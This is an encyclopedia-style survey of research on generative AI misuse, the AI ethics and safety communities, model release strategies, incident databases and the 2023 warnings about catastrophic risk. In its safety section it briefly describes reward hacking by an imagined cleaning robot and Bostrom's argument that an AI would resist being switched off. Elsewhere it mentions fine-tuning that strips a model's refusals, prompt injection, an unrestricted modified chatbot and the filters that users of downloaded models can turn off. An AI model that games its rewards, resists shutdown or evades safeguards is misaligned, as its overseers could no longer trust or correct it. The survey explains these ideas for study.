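# Generative AI, research on its misuse, and the turn toward societal-scale risk

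## The research fields and the spread of access before 2023

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. A few years earlier, few people other than specialists worked with such systems. By the spring of 2023, anyone with a web browser could use one, and a hobbyist with a good computer could run one at home. Researchers began to study how people use the tools for fraud, propaganda and other harm. In the same years, warnings that AI might cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, spread from a small part of the AI community to company laboratories, governments and the news. Scholars disagree about whether the spread of the tools caused the spread of the warnings, and about how many AI researchers joined in the warnings.

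### Basic terms

Much of the argument about access depends on what a generative system physically is. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages in building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. First, developers train the model on trillions of fragments of text, mostly taken from the internet with little selection, from which it acquires grammar and general knowledge. Then they train it on a much smaller set of good examples. Last, they collect people's preferences between alternative answers, use these to train another model that scores answers, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. The result is a large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone with this file and a powerful enough computer can run the model or train it further, for instance until it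 stops refusing dangerous requests.

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of phishing, in which a fraudster writes messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. A language model that can write these messages can also correct a student's grammar. Some studies also count careless use, such as when a lawyer cites a chatbot's invented court cases without checking them.

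An AI system causes a fairness harm when the way people built or used it leads to worse treatment or results for some groups. A hiring program that ranks women's applications lower because developers trained it on a company's past decisions causes a fairness harm, even if nobody intended it.

The remaining terms describe the scale of harm. A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to whole societies or to humanity, such as so much forged evidence that a country's courts and elections stop working. A catastrophic risk is a risk of sudden or cumulative harm to very many people, whether or not humanity survives it. For example, a terrorist group that used AI to design and release a new pathogen might kill millions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The usual example is an AI system more capable than people that permanently escapes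 their control. These categories overlap, and misuse could lead to harm in any of them, but someone who fears a catastrophe from AI does not necessarily expect extinction.

### Two research communities

Well before ChatGPT, two groups of researchers were studying what could go wrong with AI. One, AI ethics, studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI systems in use. In 2018 it gained two conferences of its own, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

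*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a paper at the first FAccT meeting, became the field's standard example. It examined commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first sorted the collections of faces that researchers used to test such programs, using dermatologists' scale of skin types. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of another, so a program could fail often on dark skin and still earn a high score. They then assembled a more balanced collection from photographs of members of parliament in African and European countries, and ran three companies' programs on it. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never rose above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These results showed that a single average can hide large differences between groups. They do not carry over directly to the face recognition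 that police use, because the programs only guessed gender and did not identify anyone.

AI ethics researchers have studied labour, surveillance and the environment, as well as the "narrow fairness harms" to which people sometimes reduce their concerns. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes the low-paid people who label data and screen content for technology companies. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) investigates American police forces' use of face recognition. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimates the carbon emissions from training language models. These studies share an interest in institutions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.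 AI ethics researchers tend to see a harmful system as the product of an unequal society, and look for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say in design, as well as in better code.

AI safety is the community that studies how to prevent severe failures, dangerous misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller trace it to philosophers, among them Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that did not yet exist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have nearly any final goal, including a pointless one. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it succeed. His best-known example is a machine told to make paperclips, which turns the Earth into paperclips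 because its goal sets no limit. Bostrom concluded that people should work out how to control such a system before anyone builds it, because they might get no second chance. His argument depends on such a system being possible and on its makers failing to give it better goals.

Two years later a group of machine-learning researchers brought the subject much closer to existing technology. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They explained their five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot:

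- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (negative side effects).
- It might cover a mess instead of cleaning it, if its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- Its owner cannot check every small decision it makes, so it must learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight).
- It should try out new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
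- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift, meaning a change between the conditions of training and those of use).

Engineers could work on any of these problems without accepting any claims about superintelligence, and many did. But the problems were still related to the older worry about it. Roytburg and Miller match side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising something smarter than its supervisor. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many in the movement came to treat preventing extinction as a moral priority.

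The fields shared some technical interests. Ethics researchers wanted automated decisions that the people affected could understand, and safety researchers wanted to understand how models worked internally. Yet the two groups seldom wrote together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted papers and authors by keyword, and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same field. The separation was not complete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work. The study period also extends past ChatGPT's launch, so these figures are only a rough guide to the years before it.

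### Degrees of access

Both communities had to consider who could access these systems, and "open" and "closed" described that access poorly. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, studied releases from 2018 to 2022 and placed them on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at its original release | What the developer can monitor or withdraw |
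|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few samples that the developer picks | DeepMind's language model Gopher | Everything, since outsiders have no access |
| Staged | A series of larger or fuller versions over time | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 | Can look for misuse between stages and delay the next one |
| Hosted | A website or chat channel; the model stays on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney; ChatGPT | Can watch use, filter requests and cut off a user |
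| Cloud or API | A connection through which outsiders' own programs send requests, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's language model GPT-3 | Can track each customer, limit the number of requests and close accounts |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B | Can choose whom to admit; has little view of use afterwards and cannot take copies back |
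| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The language models GPT-J and BLOOM | Cannot choose users, and has no reliable way to monitor or withdraw anything |

The practical divide in the table is between API access and downloading the model. Up to and including the API, every request passes through the developer's machines. Users who download the model have the file itself and can remove content filters on their own computers. Cost still keeps some people out, because the largest models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify are called open-weight models. Eiras and colleagues favour openness on balance, but they count it as a real drawback that a developer cannot roll back such a model or force users to update it. How much risk this adds is still disputed.

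Developers also decide whether to approve users one by one, a practice Solaiman calls gating. This works fairly well with a hosted model, since the developer can revoke access, but she thought it unreliable with a downloadable one because researchers share the files with one another.

In her account, controlling access to a model has drawbacks. Outsiders who can only query the model cannot audit it properly, and the decisions stay with a few rich companies whose staff seldom include the people most affected. Control also does not stop all abuse, because attackers can find weaknesses in a system through queries alone.

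### How access widened, 2020 to 2023

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API and soon charged for it. Other companies could build the model into their products, but only with OpenAI's approval and on its terms. Solaiman found that developers increasingly closed or limited access to their language models after 2019. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end of her scale, while large companies restricted access to the powerful ones. Google and DeepMind most often closed their systems entirely, and OpenAI most often chose something in between. Her list was not exhaustive, but it suggests that public use was about to grow just as the leading companies were letting outsiders see less of how their models worked.

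Stable Diffusion, from the London company Stability AI, generates images from written descriptions. Solaiman recounts that the company released a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. By the end of August 2022, anyone could officially download the model and run it on a gaming graphics card. Users who did so could turn off its filter for sexual images, and Stability AI could not detect it.

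ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. By Solaiman's measure it was less open than Stable Diffusion, since OpenAI kept the weights and ran every conversation through its servers. But it was free, and anyone with an account could use it without programming, special hardware or approval. Solaiman observed that a chat format lets a wider range of people examine a model but also raises concern about misuse. According to Eiras and colleagues, governments had until then mostly aimed their rules at deepfakes (realistic forgeries of a person's face or voice) and online rumours. Policymakers turned to general-purpose AI after ChatGPT, and Eiras and colleagues credit its launch and rapid uptake for the change, though they do not test this claim against other explanations.

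The public still could not get copies of the most capable language models. That began to change with LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but in early March someone posted the files on the internet forum 4chan. Restricting access had failed in much the way Solaiman had described a few weeks before. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those on people's own machines. Within about a week, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

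Use has grown a great deal since then. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026). Microsoft scales the estimate up from activity on its own platforms, and *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) includes a warning that the data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

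## Studies of misuse: forecasts, taxonomies and counts of incidents

Before generative AI was easy to use, researchers had few real cases of misuse to study, so they held workshops, imagined attacks and tested how models could be misused. After ChatGPT's launch, they could collect, sort and count news reports of misuse. They found a great deal of impersonation, fraud and sexual imagery, most of it made with ordinary consumer tools, and few technically advanced attacks. But these counts cover only what journalists and volunteers noticed, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is.

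### Forecasts before wide access

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to attack one another. The meeting led to a report by 26 authors, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Several of them worked at institutes that studied threats to humanity's future, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Others came from OpenAI, from universities and from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was also one of the 26. Some researchers were therefore working on both misuse and existential risk years before ChatGPT.

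*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only deliberate attempts to undermine other people's security, using technology that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It left out mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would cut corners on safety. It also noted that earlier work on AI's social effects had paid more attention to algorithmic bias than to deliberate attacks.

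Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would reduce the labour needed for attacks. A fraudster can send one clumsy email to a million people, or spend a week studying a company's accountant and write her a message that she will probably believe. This second method, spear phishing, works better but takes much more labour. If an AI system does the research and writing, the fraudster can send convincing, tailored messages to many people. Brundage and colleagues expected this to increase the number of people able to carry out such attacks, the rate of attacks and the range of targets. They also expected some attacks that people could not manage unaided, such as directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones.

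"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) considered threats to digital security (hacking and phishing), physical security (drones, or self-driving cars that an attacker causes to crash) and political security (surveillance, targeted propaganda and forged video). Some of its examples, such as impersonation with synthetic speech, later became common. Its forecasts were based on attackers' incentives and recent technical progress, such as the improvement of computer-generated faces from crude sketches in 2014 to near-photographs in 2017. This method can identify possible attacks but gives little idea of how often they will happen. The report also left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run.

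Among other measures, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and sometimes limit who can use the results. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI, which tried this a year later.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI wrote in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan for the full version. It released the full version, with 1.5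 billion parameters, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners did in those nine months. They grouped possible attackers by skill, from curious or ideologically motivated people with little ability, to programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state agencies. OpenAI's staff then monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found no direct misuse there, but they did find people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, apparently because of press coverage of the launch. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

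The partners ran their own tests, which OpenAI summarised when it released the full model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed that they could then write propaganda for each.

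OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95% of the largest model's text, but judged that rate too low for the program to be used alone. For example, suppose a machine wrote 10 of every 1,000 posts on a forum, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both machine and human writing. It would catch nine or ten of the machine's posts but also wrongly flag about 50 human ones.

The absence of misuse does not show that the staged release prevented it. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that it was still difficult to make the model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them, which may be why spammers did not use it. Their monitoring also could not reveal what state agencies were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Withholding the model could not have worked for long, because others were able to reproduce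 it. A student at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version, and students at Brown University published a similar model.

Their most accurate forecast was that someone would eventually offer a public service for producing text in bulk, though they could not say when. They warned that simple interfaces can let unskilled people do harm, as an app for making deepfakes had already done. OpenAI itself began to offer GPT-3 through an API seven months after it released the full GPT-2.

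The staged release of GPT-2 drew attention to misuse. A developer of earlier language models wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that their own warnings had made little impression, and that the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed what was possible. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but doubted it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach to the same magazine as practice for handling high-stakes research. He thought the field would one day need examples of how to do this and had none.

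*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), another large workshop study, appeared just as the period of forecasting was ending. It dealt with covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Researchers from Georgetown University, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI wrote it, drawing on a workshop they had held in October 2021. The participants included Brundage and Avin from the 2018 report, the Munich student who had reproduced GPT-2, and Margaret Mitchell, a well-known AI ethics researcher. They met more than a year before ChatGPT launched. By the time the study came out, in January 2023, anyone with an account could generate the kind of text they had discussed.

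### Bias and malicious use in one list

Other researchers tried to compile a taxonomy, or classified list, of everything that could go wrong with a language model, whether or not anyone intended harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company DeepMind, described 21 risks in six areas. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) revised the list to cover images, audio and video as well. The two versions correspond roughly as follows.

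| Area in the 2021 list | Area in the 2023 list | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Representation and toxicity | An image generator draws a church whenever a user asks for "a house of worship" |
| Information hazards | Information and safety | A model reveals private data from its training material |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | A chatbot tells someone with symptoms of an aneurysm that it is probably a hangover |
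| Malicious uses | Malicious use | A fraudster generates personal messages to many victims |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | A person comes to trust a chatbot, which steers them into unsafe behaviour |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | A company pays the people who label its data unfairly |

The first row contains much of what AI ethics researchers had studied since *Gender Shades*, and the fourth contains the subject of the 2018 report. Weidinger and colleagues drew on both fields in 2021, partly because a remedy for one harm can make another worse. For example, a filter that blocks toxic language may also block harmless text by or about a minority group, making the model work less well for that group. Engineers who looked only at abuse might miss this second harm.

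The 2021 list also marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". False information was already an observed risk, but disinformation and fraud were only anticipated. Weidinger and colleagues cited some suggestive cases. A student had used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a website popular with programmers, and few readers noticed that a machine had written it. In 2017, bots had flooded an American public consultation on internet regulation with comments, although this did not require an advanced language model. But they also reported a prediction that propagandists would find it cheaper to keep hiring people.

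In discussing scams, they tried to identify what a language model would add. Sending a mass email already cost almost nothing, so a model could hardly make that cheaper. But most scammers automated only the opening message, and a person took over when a victim replied. A model that could continue the conversation for several rounds would help scammers find the most gullible victims before spending any time on them.

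The list left out superintelligence, any risk that depended on abilities several years away, and the working conditions of the "ghost workers" whom Gray and Suri had described.

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed that developers and others test for these harms at three levels. For misinformation, a tester would first measure how often a system produces false statements, then study whether people believe them in a realistic setting, which might include a warning label. Finally, the tester would look for effects on society, such as a decline in trust in the news. For malicious use, the second level includes observing how easily someone with bad intentions can get what they want from the system.

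The team then gathered every relevant test it knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most examined only the system's output, not the people using it. Three quarters covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. This gap was unfortunate because, in later counts of incidents, impersonators mostly used audio and video.

The way a taxonomy divides harms also affects how large the literature on misuse appears to be. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (Hagendorff, 2024) grouped the issues raised in 179 publications into 19 topics. Fairness was by far the most discussed, followed by safety. Misuse had no topic of its own. Weapons came under safety, deepfakes under harmful content, and phishing under cybercrime, so the ranking alone understates how much scholars had written about misuse.

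### Counting incidents

Taxonomies can describe possible misuse, but finding out which kinds occur requires records of real events. For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched for news reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a commercial-style monitoring tool that scans millions of online sources and a manual keyword search. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant reports, 191 cases remained, and two authors independently identified the tactics in each. They counted deliberate uses of generative AI that might cause harm, as well as attacks on the systems themselves. They excluded biased or false output unless someone was deliberately exploiting it.

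In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the tools' normal abilities rather than attacking the systems. Impersonation of a real person was the most common tactic, and in 49 of 56 entries it involved audio or video. Other common tactics were creating fake online identities, producing material in bulk, and falsifying evidence. Few cases required much technical skill. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads, appeared only in demonstrations by researchers. The study found two attacks on systems outside research. One was a tool that artists could use to spoil their pictures as training data, and the other was a chatbot modified to answer without restrictions.

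Marchal and colleagues also tried to infer people's goals. The most common were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money from products or services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%), followed by harassment (6%). They present these figures as shares of cases, but the underlying table has 249 entries for 191 cases because it counts each tactic separately. Cases that combined several tactics therefore affect the percentages more. Demonstrations by researchers make up another 15% of the entries, so the percentages do not describe only criminals and propagandists.

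Some of the political cases were crude forgeries, such as a fake video in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law. In others, it is less clear that anyone broke a rule. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff filled her campaign website with invented favourable news stories. US activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to ask Congress for gun control. The study includes such cases because audiences may not know what they are hearing or because the dead cannot consent, but another researcher could reasonably leave some out.

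Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, asked the broader question of how generative AI causes harm of any kind. They combined two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, to which people submit incidents, mostly from press reports, for editors to review. They kept the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. For each, two researchers recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and every contributing failure.

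Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or about 40%, more than any other failure. The next most common failures were problems with how developers collected data (86), concealed or unwanted use (80), and "hallucination", in which a system states something false as fact (56). The most common specific harms were impersonation or identity theft (108) and political manipulation (95). The coders recorded stereotyping in only 12 incidents, but a biased system can treat thousands of people slightly worse without producing an event that anyone would report.

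When it was unclear whether an incident had harmed anyone, the coders assumed that it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision had been a mistake. The study therefore counts possible harms as well as proven ones.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded harms with the risks that researchers and developers describe. It took the harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, the researchers' 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, and the developers' risks from "model cards", the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. A language model sorted the incidents and the developers' risks into categories that human coders had already used for the researchers' risks.

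| Kind of harm | Share of recorded incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | over 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | under 1% |

The malicious incidents were mainly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (15% of all incidents) and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence (7%). Developers wrote far more about discrimination and toxic content, which made up 44% of the risks on their model cards and 27% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts overlook malicious use.

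The evidence for this is stronger for developers than for researchers, whose share is not far below that of the incidents. A framework may also list fraud once no matter how often it happens, so a lower share does not by itself show that researchers overlooked it. The 4% for developers may reflect how they document models as much as what they think about. Of 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, about 85% contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. Much of the rest was copied from other cards.

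The two studies also give different shares for malicious use, 40% and 22%, partly because they cover different technologies. The incidents in the *Risk Catalog* involve AI of every kind, including a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Li and colleagues included only generative systems, which are easier to use for forgery. Their coders could also record several failures for one incident. Neither figure estimates how often people misuse AI, because the databases contain only cases in which something went wrong.

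Researchers may classify an incident differently even when they agree about the facts. In 2023, an AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the American stock market briefly fell. The 2023 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues gives this as an example of misinformation, because people came to believe something false. A year later, Marchal and colleagues classified it as falsification, one of the misuse tactics they identified, because someone had fabricated evidence. Marchal and two others worked on both papers.

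Both classifications are reasonable, since the first describes the effect and the second describes the act. Li and colleagues' system has separate columns for harms and failures, so it can record both. But whether they count the image as malicious use might depend on whether its maker meant it as a joke, because they define malicious use as the work of a bad actor who helps to cause harm. Marchal and colleagues require only deliberate use that may lead to harm, so the same image could count as misuse in their study but not in Li and colleagues'. Anyone who compares totals from different studies has to check such definitions first.

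### Who was harmed

Li and colleagues found that people other than the user were harmed most often in the incident data, followed by society as a whole. Typical victims included someone whose face appeared in a forged video and a company whose employee believed a cloned voice. They contrast this with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI in general, which found that the user was usually the one harmed. The difference is plausible, because a forgery harms its subject or its audience more than its maker. But the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

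This pattern makes some common safeguards less useful. A warning on a chatbot's website may help a user who would otherwise trust a false answer, but a victim of impersonation will never see it. Users who gain from a harmful request also have no reason to stop using the service or complain about it.

Fraud provides the clearest examples of large losses. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a video meeting in early 2024 in which an employee of an international company was joined by computer-generated imitations of its chief financial officer and several colleagues. No one else in the meeting was real, and the company reportedly lost HK$200 million (about US$26 million). More ordinary cases involved advertisements in which a fake celebrity recommended an investment, or phone calls in the cloned voice of a relative. Impersonation long predates generative AI,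 but it used to require a talent for mimicry or a lot of preparation.

Sexual imagery harmed women and girls in particular. In the harassment cases that Marchal and colleagues studied, every target of a sexual forgery was female. Some were school pupils whose classmates had made nude images of them to bully them, and others were journalists or celebrities. Sexual forgeries of adults were linked to profit more often than to harassment, 11 times compared with 8. Some people sold videos of celebrities, and others charged customers to "undress" a photograph of anyone they chose. Li and colleagues found that in the incidents where the undressing tool was known, its makers had built it on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, whose filter users can switch off.

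Child sexual abuse material appears only about ten times in the data of Marchal and colleagues. This count is a poor guide to the material's extent, because people who find it report it to hotlines and the police, and newspapers hear of few cases. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) explains why generated images create a special problem for the people who handle these reports. Platforms detect known abuse images with a perceptual hash, a short code, calculated from a picture, that stays almost the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture. Software compares the hash of each upload with a shared list. This has worked because the same few hundred thousand images have kept circulating.

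A newly generated image is not on any list of known abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, received more than 20 million reports in 2024. That figure covers abuse material of all kinds and does not show how much of it people made with AI. In 2023, a single viral image led to more than a million reports in one day, and the staff could cope only because software grouped the copies together. The same number of different images would have had to go through the system separately, which suggests that large numbers of AI-generated images could overwhelm the staff.

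Kelley and colleagues held six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. In all five fields, the specialists expected generative AI to help attackers first, by making harmful material faster and easier to produce. Later, they expected it to help defenders find and investigate that material and to spare human moderators from seeing some of the worst of it. The specialists have first-hand experience of the work, but their views of the future are forecasts, much like those of 2018. Most of the researchers work for Google, which has AI products and platforms to protect.

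### What the press does not see

Counts based on news reports favour events that make a good story, such as a forged video of a president, which is easy to explain and has a famous victim. An employee who secretly relies on a chatbot at work has good reason to keep quiet, as does a company that finds a fault in its own model before release. The databases that Li and colleagues used also define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it should be sudden, so gradual harms hardly appear. Among the 499 incidents, the coders recorded job loss once and environmental harm twice.

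Journalists may also miss successful misuse, because a good forgery can go unrecognised and a fraud victim may be too embarrassed to talk. The studies also do not measure older methods of deception. Marchal and Xu note that, on anecdotal evidence, people still manipulate content more often with traditional tools, such as photo editing, than with AI. Counting political forgeries does not show how many minds they changed. Marchal and colleagues found that influencing opinion was the most common goal of misuse, but Kelley and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that AI's effects on elections have so far been subtler than people feared.

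AI companies can see some misuse that journalists cannot, because requests to a hosted model pass through their servers. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and described more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including criminals, scammers and covert propagandists (OpenAI, 2025). According to a passage quoted by CyberScoop, these groups were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. They used it to write more convincing phishing emails, develop malware and gather information about targets. Whether AI gives attackers new abilities is a separate question, which matters most for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

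The influence operations in OpenAI's later reports show the same mixture of old and new. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose operators used ChatGPT to translate and write posts and to generate batches of short comments. The comments then appeared on X and Telegram from accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. OpenAI observed that the campaigns in the report achieved very different results, although all used AI-generated material.

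The records can also reveal plans that never produced anything public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also asked it to edit status reports about other secret operations. OpenAI inferred from these requests that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress critics at home and abroad. An incident database would probably not have recorded any of this.

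These reports have their own biases. A company can monitor only its own services, so it learns nothing about people who run open-weight models on their own computers. It also decides which cases to publish and who is responsible, and outsiders usually cannot check the accounts and messages behind its conclusions. Its business interests may affect which cases it publishes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) features a network from China that secretly campaigned against building data centres in the United States. The company's description may be accurate, but Americans were already arguing about data centres, and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it needs them for its products.

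In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned another group of accounts, probably from Russia. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, describes how the operators promoted a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. They used ChatGPT to write posts for it and published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia's worldview. The operators did not need elaborate deepfakes or a large bot network, and readers would have found articles, rankings and social media accounts with no obvious forgery among them.

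## How extinction and security warnings reached laboratories and governments

Most recorded incidents involved impersonation and fraud, but the warnings that reached governments after ChatGPT's launch were mainly about biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that people could no longer control. Within eight months of the first big public letter, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm. In 2025 the American and British governments began to talk more about security than safety, and in 2026 the debate about extinction resumed more intensely than before.

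### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The company also published a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and its efforts to reduce them. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, counted 11 risks in the card, including disinformation and the chance that people would find dangerous uses for harmless-looking tools. A commercial drug-discovery model, for example, had generated a list of more than 40,000 potential poisons in about six hours, including the nerve agent VX, though an attacker would still have to make the chemicals. OpenAI also expected competition between companies and states to push safety aside, but it gave no details of how it had built GPT-4.

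Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write common safety rules, which independent auditors would then enforce.

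Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes two of the letter's questions, about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. The letter was broader than its reputation. The signatories also asked about propaganda and automating jobs, and they called for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. Their first footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside DeepMind's 2021 list of harms and a well-known critique of large language models that Gebru co-wrote.

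The letter calling for a six-month pause eventually collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that few signatures came from the leading laboratories. None of those laboratories announced a pause. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little, and a week after the letter he argued in *Time* that developers should shut the work down altogether.

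At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google. His research on neural networks underlies most current AI, and he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he said he left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to think about the effect on Google, which he said had behaved responsibly. He no longer believed, as he once had, that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

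Besides superintelligence, Hinton worried about lost jobs, forgeries so common that people could not tell what was true, and "bad actors" who might use AI to manipulate elections or start violence. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?*, a reprinted Associated Press story, described a debate between people worried about future machines and people worried about systems already in use. It quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying that existing systems were making inequality worse. LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, was more optimistic than either of his fellow prize-winners.

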